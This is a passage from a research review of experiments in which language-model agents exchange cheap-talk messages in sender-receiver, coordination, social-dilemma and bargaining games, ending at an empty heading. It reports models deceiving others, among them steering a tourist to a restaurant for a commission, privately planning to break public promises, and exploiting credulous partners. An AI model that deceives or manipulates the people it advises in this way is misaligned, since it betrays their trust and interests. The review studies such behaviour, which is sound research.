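| Reports under conflict | Messages give only rough information, and none if the bias is large | Senders reveal too much and exaggerate by predictable amounts. Receivers sometimes correct too little | More honesty than among people, and more credulity. Told to maximise its payoff, a sender exaggerates |
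| Stag hunt | Both outcomes are equilibria. By Aumann's argument, "stag" tells the listener nothing | With one speaker, 86% success if the message comes before the choice and 38% if it comes after. With two speakers, results range from 19% to about 90% | Mostly true announcements and frequent success. The order in which the program asks for message and move may matter |
| One-shot dilemma | Promises change nothing, and nobody cooperates | Talk helps, but written messages help less than meeting. People kept 79% of free-text promises in a trust game and about 10% of form promises in a prisoner's dilemma | Frequent promises, which agents often keep. Told to maximise their payoff, they break many more |
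| Bargaining over private values | Traders capture at most 84% of the gains when limits are spread evenly, with or without talk | Up to 98% with talk, but 70% to 81% in one study of typed chat | Modest gains from talk. An agent that reveals its limit to one that doesn't gets a worse price |
| Repeated pricing | Collusion is possible if sellers are patient enough, but so is competition | Talk raises prices and profits. Threats help most, and collusion can outlast the talk | Higher prices with a message channel than without one, unless training leads the agents to refuse to collude |

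## Experiments in which language models report private information

*Truthful AI Advisors* puts language models in the role of the apple supplier from section 2. A prompt tells the model the state (a number between 0 and 1), its bias and what each side wants, then asks for one short message to a receiver, who will then choose an action. The experiment used five biases, from 0 to 0.12, and collected 39,569 messages from eight models. Four were older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B), and four were newer models that reason at length before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3).

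### More candour than equilibrium allows

The researchers scored the messages by normalised mutual information. Section 1 used mutual information to compare messages with moves, but here it compares the state with the action that a receiver who knows the sender's habits would take after the message. They sorted states and actions into 20 equal bins and divided the mutual information by its largest possible value, so babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1. With a bias of 0.12, a sender in the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the state is above or below 0.26, which scores 0.18.

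Across the eight models, the score was between 0.82 and 0.96 when there was a bias, while the most informative equilibrium allows only 0.18 to 0.53. The table gives results for the four older models, and its last column shows the straight line that best fits their reports.

| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Models' score | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.007 + 0.999 × state |
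| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.035 + 0.994 × state |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.077 + 0.968 × state |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.130 + 0.904 × state |

The scores fell as the bias rose, as theory predicts, but the models mostly announced the state plus their bias instead of dividing the scale into intervals. A supplier who did this, with a demand of 40 crates and a bias of 4, would forecast about 43. Some of the information lost at higher biases was probably lost at the top of the scale, where the state plus the bias would exceed 1.

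A level-1 sender from section 4 would talk the same way, and so would a sender in Kartik's model whose cost of lying, k, was 1. As with the human senders, the messages alone don't show which explanation is right. A model may also have learned from human text that advisers shade their figures.

In this experiment the models gained nothing by exaggerating. The receiver was a statistical decoder rather than another model, a formula that predicts the state from the number in the message. For each model, bias and prompt, the researchers fitted the decoder to four fifths of the messages and applied it to the rest, so its predictions already allowed for the exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, the decoder's average loss was 0.0103, against 0.0352 in the most informative equilibrium. The sender's loss works out at about 0.025, half of its loss in that equilibrium. Both sides therefore did better than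 in equilibrium, but a sender who reported the true state would have done at least as well.

The score differed little, by less than 0.04, between a prompt that told the model to maximise its own payoff and one that told it accurate and honest communication was important. Which prompt scored higher depended on the decoder. These results don't settle whether a model exaggerates more when told to maximise its payoff, which section 5 predicted, because a model that exaggerated more but just as consistently would get the same score.

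To check whether the older models understood the game, the researchers also asked them for each side's ideal action. Claude answered correctly 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 10 times and Llama once. Llama may therefore have repeated the number in its prompt without choosing whether to be honest. Excluding Llama hardly changes the results.

### Two measurement errors

Decoding the messages from embeddings alone reverses the main finding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and researchers often convert text into this form before analysing it. Embeddings capture the topic of a sentence well, but they don't preserve the value of a string like "0.0592", and 98.4% of the older models' messages contained a number. Decoders that used only embeddings gave average scores of 0.30 and 0.24 across the four positive biases, close to the equilibrium average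 of 0.32. From these scores, a researcher would have concluded that the models were about as vague as theory predicts.

The problem showed up in a check at zero bias, where the models had no reason to distort their reports and a working decoder should recover the state almost perfectly. The embedding decoder explained 53% of the variation in the state, below the 80% minimum the researchers had set. The decoder that read the numbers explained 99%.

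The researchers had also planned to count how many intervals each model used. Their procedure applied a penalty of 5.3 for every interval, but the total variation it could explain was about 17, so it could never find more than two intervals, even in data from an artificial sender that used seven. At a bias of 0.12, where the equilibrium has exactly two intervals, this error would have looked like confirmation of the theory. The researchers later corrected the procedure and tested it on senders whose strategy they knew.

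### Ability or inclination

The models may have revealed so much because they could not work out the equilibrium. To test this, the researchers told all eight models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. As a control, they repeated the test with a count two higher, for which no equilibrium exists. The table shows how often each model named the correct equilibrium interval across the four positive biases.

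| Model | Told the correct count | Told a count two too high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% to 99% | 9% to 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% to 80% | 0% to 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% to 64% | 0% to 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% to 45% | 0% to 1% |
| Four older models | 0% | 0% |

The newer models could often compute the boundaries, which requires solving the indifference conditions from section 2, so a lack of ability alone does not explain why they were candid without the hint. It may explain the older models' candour.

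In the control, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only newer model that ignored the impossible count at all often. If the newer models had been working out the equilibrium for themselves and needed only a nudge to play it, many would have ignored the count. The other models seem to have treated it as an instruction about what kind of message to send, so their responses to the hint show what they can compute but not what they would choose.

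Following the hint also left the models worse off. At a bias of 0.01, a sender loses 0.0001 on average if it reveals everything to a receiver who reads it correctly, and 0.0034 in the equilibrium with seven intervals. Candour was a good strategy against this decoder because it was fitted to the sender's own habits and always interpreted the sender correctly. A stranger may not do so, and one who took the message literally would have given the exaggerating models almost exactly what they wanted.

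### Advice for a commission

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), the receiver is also a language model. One model plays Maya, a food blogger in Honolulu, and another plays Alex, a tourist who wants authentic local food. Maya knows that Luau is the authentic restaurant and that Coco, which is overpriced but photogenic, will pay her a 20% commission for every new guest. Pham told Maya in one condition to put commissions first and lie if necessary, and in the other to balance her business needs against her reputation.

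GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each played Maya. When the prompt told them to deceive, most of them steered nearly every Alex to Coco. Without that instruction, three of the four models still recommended Coco in most trials when Alex fully trusted Maya and both could see records of past consultations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85%. When Alex trusted Maya less, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama recommended Coco in at most half of trials. Across the conditions without an instruction to deceive, Maya's attempts to steer Alex to Coco succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

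These results look very different from the candid reports in *Truthful AI Advisors*, but the tasks also differ. A sender reporting a number can distort it slightly and still reveal almost everything, whereas Maya has to recommend one of two restaurants. The milder prompt also told her that her business needs mattered, which gives a model some licence to favour the commission.

Alex's near-total compliance is weak evidence that he is credulous. His prompt said that he had paid $200 for the consultation, had little time to look for alternatives and expected to book a restaurant that Maya suggested. It did not mention the commission. Luau was the authentic restaurant in every run, so Maya's recommendation could not vary with the facts, and Alex never had to choose without advice. The experiment does show that some models will give bad advice for money without being told to deceive anyone. An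 experiment can measure how well a receiver resists deception only if the receiver has some way to notice a lie.

### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a test. A Claude model makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot observe, for example which of two routes to take. Four scouts, which are scripts rather than models, each report on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Because the scouts' reports overlap, its reports end up contradicting the honest ones. Anthropic never tells the Claude model that any scout might be unreliable.

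Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" excludes a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Claude's Sonnet models fell to as low as 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 0.85. In general, newer models closed more of the accuracy gap between trusting everyone and identifying the liar perfectly.

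This is better evidence of credulity than Alex's bookings, because a simple rule using the same reports could have done better. The test is fairly easy in that a scout that lies at a steady rate soon reveals itself, whereas the enemy in Sobel's model from section 2 saves the lie for high stakes. But a listener with no reason to suspect anyone must first think of the possibility that a scout is lying, which makes the test harder.

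More suspicion would not always help. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents in which the decisive facts were split among the members and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. To choose correctly, the agents had to share what they alone knew and believe a lone dissenter who did the same. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models.

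### When the receiver can pay to check

Receivers are warier when they know what the sender wants. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes MixTalk, a game about a job application, a medical insurance claim or a used car. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about the case and writes a message that may state, distort or omit any of them. Half of the facts are checkable. The receiver can run a few checks, each at a cost, and then estimates every fact.

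The receiver earns more for accurate estimates, but each check lowers its payoff. The sender gains if the receiver overrates certain facts, but it loses some of its payoff with every claim and is penalized if a check exposes a false one. Both sides know these incentives. Only the claims that nobody can check resemble cheap talk, though making them still lowers the sender's payoff.

Five models played both roles against one another, with these average payoffs.

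| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that "sender and receiver competence are largely inverse". Kimi and Gemini fit this description, but GPT-4.1 mini was poor in both roles. Across all five models, the correlation between the two columns is positive, at about 0.3, and turns negative only if GPT-4.1 mini is left out. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off.

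GPT-4.1 mini did very poorly as a receiver because it spent far more on checks than the other models. Its estimates were about as accurate as theirs, so the poor result does not show that it believed everything. As a sender, it made no false claims but left out more than half of the facts, weighted by importance.

The receivers were not generally credulous either. Mahmud and colleagues found that receivers' estimates departed from the senders' claims in cases that made up 41% to 56% of the total weight, again measured by importance, though even a small adjustment counted as a departure. Some of these departures were from true claims. They made up 22% of the weight for GPT-5 mini, compared with 5% to 7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

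Differences between the prompts may explain the contrast with the scouts more than differences between the models. MixTalk's instructions state that the sender profits from inflated estimates, whereas Anthropic's listener had to discover the liar without help. A direct test would run the same model on the same messages with and without that warning.

Mahmud and colleagues tested what the checks contributed by pairing a Grok sender with a GPT-5 mini receiver and changing the rules. When claims cost nothing and the receiver could check none of them, the sender lied much more about every kind of fact. The receiver became more suspicious and pessimistic, but its estimates were still less accurate than with checks. When the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most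 accurate under this rule.

This sender, at least, adjusted its honesty to the chance of exposure. However, the cheap-talk version removed both the cost of claims and the checks on them, and the comparison involved only one pair of models. It also had no receiver who saw no message, so it shows that free claims informed the receiver less than checkable ones, but not whether they left the receiver better or worse off than relying on its prior beliefs.

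Telling a Grok receiver which kinds of claims the most successful receivers had checked, and how many checks they had made, reduced its verification costs by up to 19% without retraining or any loss of accuracy.

### Does training on payoffs bring the equilibrium back?

Programs that learn only from payoffs are not trained on human text or trained to be honest, so their behavior shows what incentives alone can produce.

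Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let two such programs learn together in a small version of the supplier's game, with six states, six messages and eleven actions. Both used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each choice earns in each situation. It increasingly favours the choice with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries the others. The messages had no meaning at the start, so the programs had to develop meanings for them while one of them was learning to exploit those meanings.

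Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each bias. The programs nearly always settled into an equilibrium, after between 200,000 and 3.2 million rounds depending on how quickly they stopped experimenting. The sender revealed less as the bias rose, and when the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3 the pair reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. They babbled only when no informative equilibrium existed. At smaller biases they often conveyed less information than equilibrium allowed, the opposite of what the language models did.

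In one variant, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored every message, and the sender did better. The sender successfully manipulated the receiver even though the receiver was learning from its own losses. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect this happened because the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions.

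These simulations suggest that payoff training removes over-communication. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, show that this depends on the receiver. Their sender also uses Q-learning, but their receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and gives the best possible reply. They prove that if the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states, the sender never settles into any equilibrium of the game.

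In their simulations, which used 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the meanings of the messages kept cycling. The sender used a single message for a group of the highest states. Below that group it revealed the state almost exactly, but in each state it gradually learned to send the message for a higher one. The receiver adjusted its interpretation, and the sender switched to a higher message again. Eventually the sender stopped using the original lowest message in the lowest state and sent it only when experimenting at random. The receiver then treated that message as uninformative and chose a middling action, so the sender began to use it for middling states.

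As in section 2, correcting for a known exaggeration encourages more of it. Here the sender never stops exaggerating, but the receiver keeps up with it, so the messages stay informative. Both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium. The decoder in *Truthful AI Advisors* also had the advantage of knowing how the sender talked. Calvano and colleagues expect a receiver that learns more slowly than the sender to get less information, and think communication might even collapse into babbling.

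Even with no bias, the sender did not become perfectly honest. Because it sometimes sent messages at random, the receiver treated extreme messages with caution and chose actions nearer the middle. The sender then gained by exaggerating, and ended up using one message for several extreme states. Every simulation still achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit from communication.

Neither study trained a language model, and section 8 turns to bargaining agents that learned from their payoffs. A language model would also start with words that already have meanings. Calvano and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding a small penalty for departing from a message's literal meaning, or a share of receivers who took messages literally. The same patterns appeared, except that the sender now used the natural words. If this result carries over to language models, a model trained on payoffs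 could keep using ordinary figures while the amount a receiver should subtract from them kept changing.

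## Experiments in which language models announce what they will do

When an agent announces a move before making it, an experimenter can compare the announcement with what the agent then did. To find out whether the announcement affected other agents, the experimenter also has to compare them with agents that received no message or a meaningless one. Few experiments on language models include this second comparison.

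### One word before a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four language models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) play a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters earned nothing and each hare hunter earned 3. An agent could therefore expect to earn more by hunting stag if it saw more than a 30% chance that all three others would do the same. Without messages, the cooperation rate was 0%. When each agent could first broadcast one word, the reported rate was 48.3%, and in the rounds where the models cooperated, 73% of the words were "stag".

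The 48.3% is probably half the true figure. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) cites the same result as 96.7%, and Lahlou is an author of both papers. The conference version that Madmoun and Lahlou published in 2026 also gives 48.3%. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups made up of two pairs of models, each pair from one family. With messages, these groups have a reported cooperation rate of 50.0%, but the true rate must have been 100%, because they averaged 30 points over three rounds with no variation, which is possible only if all four agents hunted stag every time. A likely cause of the halving is that an agent with messages responds twice per round, once with a word and once with a move, and the analysis counted the words as moves other than "stag".

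The difference changes the direction of the effect in the groups of paired models, as well as the headline result. Messages slightly lowered cooperation in these groups, from 52.2% to 50.0%, according to the reported figures, but raised it to 100% according to the corrected figure.

A rate of 96.7% would be close to the 90% that human pairs reached when both could speak, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the word itself. The prompt with messages also included an instruction to send a word that would help the agents coordinate, while the prompt without messages included one to consider "the risk of coordination failure". A fairer test would have kept the instruction to coordinate and scrambled the words. The agents also had little reason to lie, because a hare hunter earned 3 whatever the others did. Aumann's objection, that a hare hunter would say "stag" too,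 therefore has little force here.

In another game, talk increased cooperation but left the agents poorer. Each of four agents received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Agents could then punish one another, spending one token to take away three of another agent's. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128. Every contributed token added 0.6 to the group's total, so the loss must have come from punishment.

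When Madmoun and Lahlou multiplied the pot by 4 instead, messages raised contributions to 100% and payoffs rose too. But with four players, each contributed token returned exactly one token to its contributor, so no player had anything to gain by keeping tokens.

### When one agent says "stag" and hunts hare

El Mir and colleagues replaced one or two of the four agents with scripts that always said "stag" but hunted hare. Groups played five rounds and saw all previous messages and moves. The table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag.

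| Scripted defectors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

In the first round, nearly all the agents believed the message "stag", which was reasonable because none had yet lied. One betrayal then cut cooperation by more than half. The paper reports that about half of the agents kept cooperating after detecting the betrayal, but that average includes the first round. With one defector, the average cooperation rate over the later rounds was 38%.

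Even 38% is hard to justify by the fifth round. By then the same agent had said "stag" and hunted hare four times, and one hare hunter was enough to ruin the hunt. Qwen and Llama mostly returned to the stag after being betrayed, while Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in every game. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for those that did not. In one fifth-round transcript, Qwen wrote that earlier hunts had failed but that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust. This was credulous, because the record of moves available to the model contradicted those words.

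GPT-4o sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one set of groups, it hunted hare in the first round of 8 of 13 games, before anyone had betrayed it. In one transcript, it cited the players' different capitalisations of "stag" as a possible sign of poor coordination.

The false messages hurt the listeners but didn't benefit the liar, which earned 3 points per round by hunting hare and would have earned the same without sending messages. El Mir and colleagues also tried a defector that said "stag" every time but hunted hare only half the time. It averaged 2.64 points, compared with 2.37 for the others. They describe this as an 11% premium, but each average has a margin of error of more than 0.7, and the defector would have earned more by always hunting hare. A stag hunt in which hare hunters earn more when others hunt stag would show whether language models can benefit from such lies.

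El Mir and colleagues then removed the defectors and limited whose words each agent could see. Agents hunted stag 35% of the time when the prompt disclosed that they could see only their two neighbours' words, and every time when the experimenters hid the same words without telling them. The researchers conclude that agents cooperate less when they think about what they cannot see. That may be true, but some of the drop probably came from the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which appeared only in the prompt that disclosed the limits. That prompt also instructed agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and the other prompt did not include the number of players.

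### Meaning or mere text

Lorè and colleagues, whose dummy-text test appears in section 1, measured how consistently language models act when they can talk. Each of 19,200 pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played ten rounds of one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other one sentence before every round. Averaged over models, games and settings, agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

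Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B account for 87% of this average drop. Without messages, their agents switched actions more than 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin every round. Most alternated between the two actions for the whole game, even in a game where one action was better whatever the partner did. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma 2 9B and 8 in Falcon 3 7B.

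Messages raised the agents' average payoffs in all four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 72% of rounds with messages and 42% without. This is consistent with theory, because the agents didn't know when the game would end. But these results alone don't show whether the agents were responding to what their partners said or whether any extra text would have broken their habit of alternating.

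The replay test resolves this only partly. For Granite and Gemma, the partner's latest message did not reduce expected switching compared with no message. Granite's large improvement in full games must therefore have come from something else, such as earlier messages, the different history they produced, or Granite's own announcements, which it could also read. Real messages lowered expected switching in all four models, by 5 to 21 points, compared with dummy text that seemed to come from the partner. However, that dummy text raised expected switching in every model compared with no message. Qwen was the only model in which the partner's real message clearly lowered expected switching compared with no message, plain dummy text, and dummy text that seemed to come from the partner.

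In a further test, the models received one of two fixed messages, in which the partner said it would either seek mutual benefit or put its own score first. The effect depended on what the partner had just done. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish message raised expected switching in Gemma by 12 points if the partner had just chosen A, the cooperative action in the prisoner's dilemma, and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had just chosen B. Gemma evidently interpreted the message in light of the partner's record, which a test with a single fixed history would not have shown.

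Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had earlier tested the same small models on the prisoner's dilemma alone. They told agents to treat their partner's statements with caution, but messages still made average cooperation follow a smoother path in most cases. The effect was again largest for the most erratic models. In a neutral setting, Qwen's typical deviation from its own trend fell from 0.37 without messages to 0.06 with them, on a scale where cooperation runs from 0 to 1. Falcon's deviation was only 0.05 without messages, and adding them made no clear difference.

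Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model that doesn't alternate between actions has less to gain from a sentence that steadies its choices. An agent can also be consistent without being honest, for example by promising to cooperate and then defecting every round.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies a much larger model, GPT-5.2, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against people. Each participant plays seven games of uncertain length. Some play the model without messages, some exchange messages with it once before each game, and some do so before every round. A fourth group exchanges messages with another person before every round. Comparing the first three groups can show whether messages change cooperation between people and the model, and whether one exchange before each game is enough. The design cannot show whether messages help more with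 a person than with a machine, because no human pairs play without them. The study omits that group because earlier experiments had already established that messages help people cooperate.

### Promises that the models did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they say they will do. Nine models played six one-shot games with three to five players and broke 56.6% of their announcements. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

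However, Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements instead of having the models make them. In the prompt, they stated what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. They did this so that every model would face the same opportunities to break its announcements. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. Vanberg's experiment with people gives some reason to doubt this, because participants kept their own promises more often than they honoured promises somebody else had made.

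The assigned announcements also make the headline rate hard to interpret. In one game, players can put up to 5 tokens into a shared pool, and each earns most by contributing nothing. The experiment covered every possible combination of announcements, so a model that ignored its announcement and always contributed nothing would break five out of six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B all scored 83%.

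In a game with two moves, ignoring the announcement in the same way would produce a rate of 50%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored exactly 50% in one such game, the diner's dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each earns most by ordering the expensive dish. These models seem to have chosen the best move regardless of the sentence about what they had announced, so their scores partly reflect how many moves each game offered.

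The models' explanations fit this reading. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and most of it showed little or no awareness that the model was not doing what it had announced. The prompt had asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed without mentioning it.

The study also sorted the breaches by who would gain if everyone else kept their word. When a model could gain without hurting the group, it broke its announcement in that way 73% of the time on average. When its gain would hurt the group, it did so 38% of the time. This breakdown is more useful than a count of lies, but the other players existed only as numbers in the prompt, so the study cannot show whether breaking the announcements would have misled anyone.

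### Promises that the models chose

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrected both problems. A group of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements in turn and chose their moves after seeing all the announcements. After each round, they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The agents were prompted to maximise their own payoffs.

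The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of breaches in which the private plan already differed from the announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: players split the bill equally | 97% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 27% (98%) |
| El Farol bar: going out pays only if under half go | 49% (32%) | 99% (100%) | 37% (74%) |
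| Shared lake: too large a catch leaves everyone with nothing | 74% (54%) | 10% (28%) | 54% (89%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: someone must give up $1, or everyone loses $5 | 29% (4%) | 66% (87%) | 62% (44%) |
| Public goods: contributions help the group but cost the giver | 26% (92%) | 88% (95%) | 20% (92%) |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 25% (75%) | 0% (–) |

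No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Llama varied the most, from 10% to 99%. The paper gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for a single model, but the 0% belongs to Claude and the 98.6% to Llama.

Across all these groups, agents broke about 49% of their announcements, and about 79% of those breaches were already in the agent's private plan. Unplanned breaches make sense in the El Farol bar game and the volunteer's dilemma, where the best move depends on what the others will do. An agent that sincerely says it will go to the bar, and then hears three others say the same, has a good reason to stay at home. Most of GPT-5.2's breaches in these two games were changes of mind like this rather than lies.

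The private plans are better evidence of what the agents intended than the public messages alone, but the design encouraged agents to separate what they said from what they did. The planning prompt asked for the intended move and the public message as separate items, and each agent saw its own plan again before speaking and before moving. Shi and colleagues add that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the move.

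In the first round of both the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke 90% to 100% of their promises, much like the students in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. According to the prediction in Section 5, agents told to maximise their payoff should break many more promises than agents with neutral instructions. The high rates are consistent with that prediction but don't confirm it, because there were no agents with neutral instructions for comparison.

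Both models became more truthful as the public goods game went on. By the last round, GPT-5.2 was acting against 5% of its announcements and Claude 8%. But GPT-5.2's average payoff had settled at 5.03, almost exactly what players get when nobody contributes, so its agents were truthfully announcing that they would contribute nothing. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50, so its agents were also contributing more.

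In the weakest-link game, the players' interests largely coincide, and an announcement of high effort is self-committing if everybody believes it. Claude's agents kept their word in every round and earned the maximum of 5.00. GPT-5.2's agents told the truth 85% of the time but earned only 0.62. Honest announcements helped when the agents announced high effort, but did little good when the group had settled on low effort.

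### Saying "expensive" and ordering cheap

In the diner's dilemma, five players split a bill equally. The expensive dish gives a player $10 of enjoyment and adds $8 to the bill, while the cheap dish gives $5 and adds $2. Each player ends up with $3 if all order cheap and $2 if all order expensive. A player who switches from cheap to expensive gains $5 of enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra $6, so the switch is worth $3.80 to that player whatever the others order. It costs each of the others $1.20.

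| Model | Announcements broken | Average payoff | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | $2.99 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | $2.00 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27% | $2.00 | 2.58 |

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements almost equally often. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap order and then placed the expensive one. Llama did the opposite, and its cheap orders left every member of its group about $1 better off than the members of the other two groups. Claude's agents began by announcing the cheap order and placing the expensive one, then mostly switched to announcing the expensive order truthfully, which saved nobody any money.

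Llama's announcements were false, but nothing suggests that they hurt the listeners by misleading them into a worse choice, since the expensive dish is the best reply to any announcement. They were also informative in section 1's sense, because anyone who knew the habit could predict the order by reversing the word. A monitor that counted broken promises would still rate the Llama group as the worst of the three. The agents made a similar mistake when they gave one another trust ratings barely above the minimum while all of them were cooperating.

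It is unclear why Llama produces these messages. Its agents may have ignored the announcements altogether, and a control group without messages would show whether they order the cheap dish anyway.

### Mixed groups

Llama's generosity cost it money when it played with other models. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 per round, while they earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and did not close over ten rounds. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, the two models earned almost the same because all the agents ordered the expensive dish.

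The players split the bill equally, so in any round a player who orders the expensive dish ends up $5 ahead of one who orders the cheap one. The $1.55 gap between Llama and GPT-5.2 therefore means that Llama ordered the expensive dish 31 percentage points less often than GPT-5.2. It ordered it 52 points less often than Claude.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models read announcements. On their account, Llama treats "cheap" from the others as a commitment and orders cheap in response, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. If so, Llama is credulous and the others are successfully manipulating it. But Llama also ordered cheap when the other four agents were Llamas announcing "expensive", so it cooperated without any promise from the others. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, also ordered cheap in 83% to 90% of cases across all combinations of announcements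 in the one-shot study. Llama models may simply favour the cheap dish whatever the other agents announce. An experimenter could test this by keeping the game fixed and changing only those announcements.

The explanation is contradicted by one result, in which two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.85 more per round than the others. Earnings gaps were mostly smaller outside the diner's dilemma, but in the El Farol bar, a single Claude agent among four Llamas earned over $7 more per round than they did. A company could not have predicted these results from how a model behaved among copies of itself.

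### What a binding contract would change

Announcements don't change the $3.80 that a diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but a binding contract could. If all five players agreed beforehand to an enforceable $4 fine for ordering it, the cheap dish would become each player's best choice. Llama would no longer lose by cooperating with GPT-5.2, and no player would have to work out how the other models use words. Enforcing the fine would require someone who can observe the orders and collect the money.

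Repeated play can also sustain cooperation when agents don't trust each other's messages, but it works best when the same agents keep meeting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation among LLM agents in the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Shi and colleagues report that cooperation from repeated play in this benchmark deteriorated when agents' partners varied. This fits the theory in section 3, because an agent that cheats one partner and moves on to another may escape punishment. An enforced fine would still apply, so a binding contract can help most among agents that meet only once.

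## Bargaining experiments in which agents can lie about their limits

Unlike the agents in the diner's dilemma, bargainers usually don't know what the others stand to gain. A buyer who claims a low limit deserves little trust, for the reasons given in section 3. In a 2026 experiment, researchers in Edinburgh studied how often language models make such claims and whether they benefit from making them.

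Two copies of the same model haggled over one of ten cheap goods, such as a loaf of bread or a bag of salt. In each round, both agents simultaneously wrote a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices. Otherwise, each read the other's message and price and tried again. The prompt gave every agent a reservation price, which was also the price at which it could trade in an outside market if the talks failed.

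There were four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from, with every value equally likely. Five models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B) each played 320 trials.

GPT-5.2 then acted as judge. Except where both sides knew everything, it read each transcript alongside the true limits and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's limit, 1 meant misleading claims that were not technically lies, and 2 meant withholding damaging facts without misleading anyone. For credulity, 0 meant distrusting everything, 2 meant weighing claims critically, and 4 meant trusting the other side even against one's own interest.

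### Lies that did not pay

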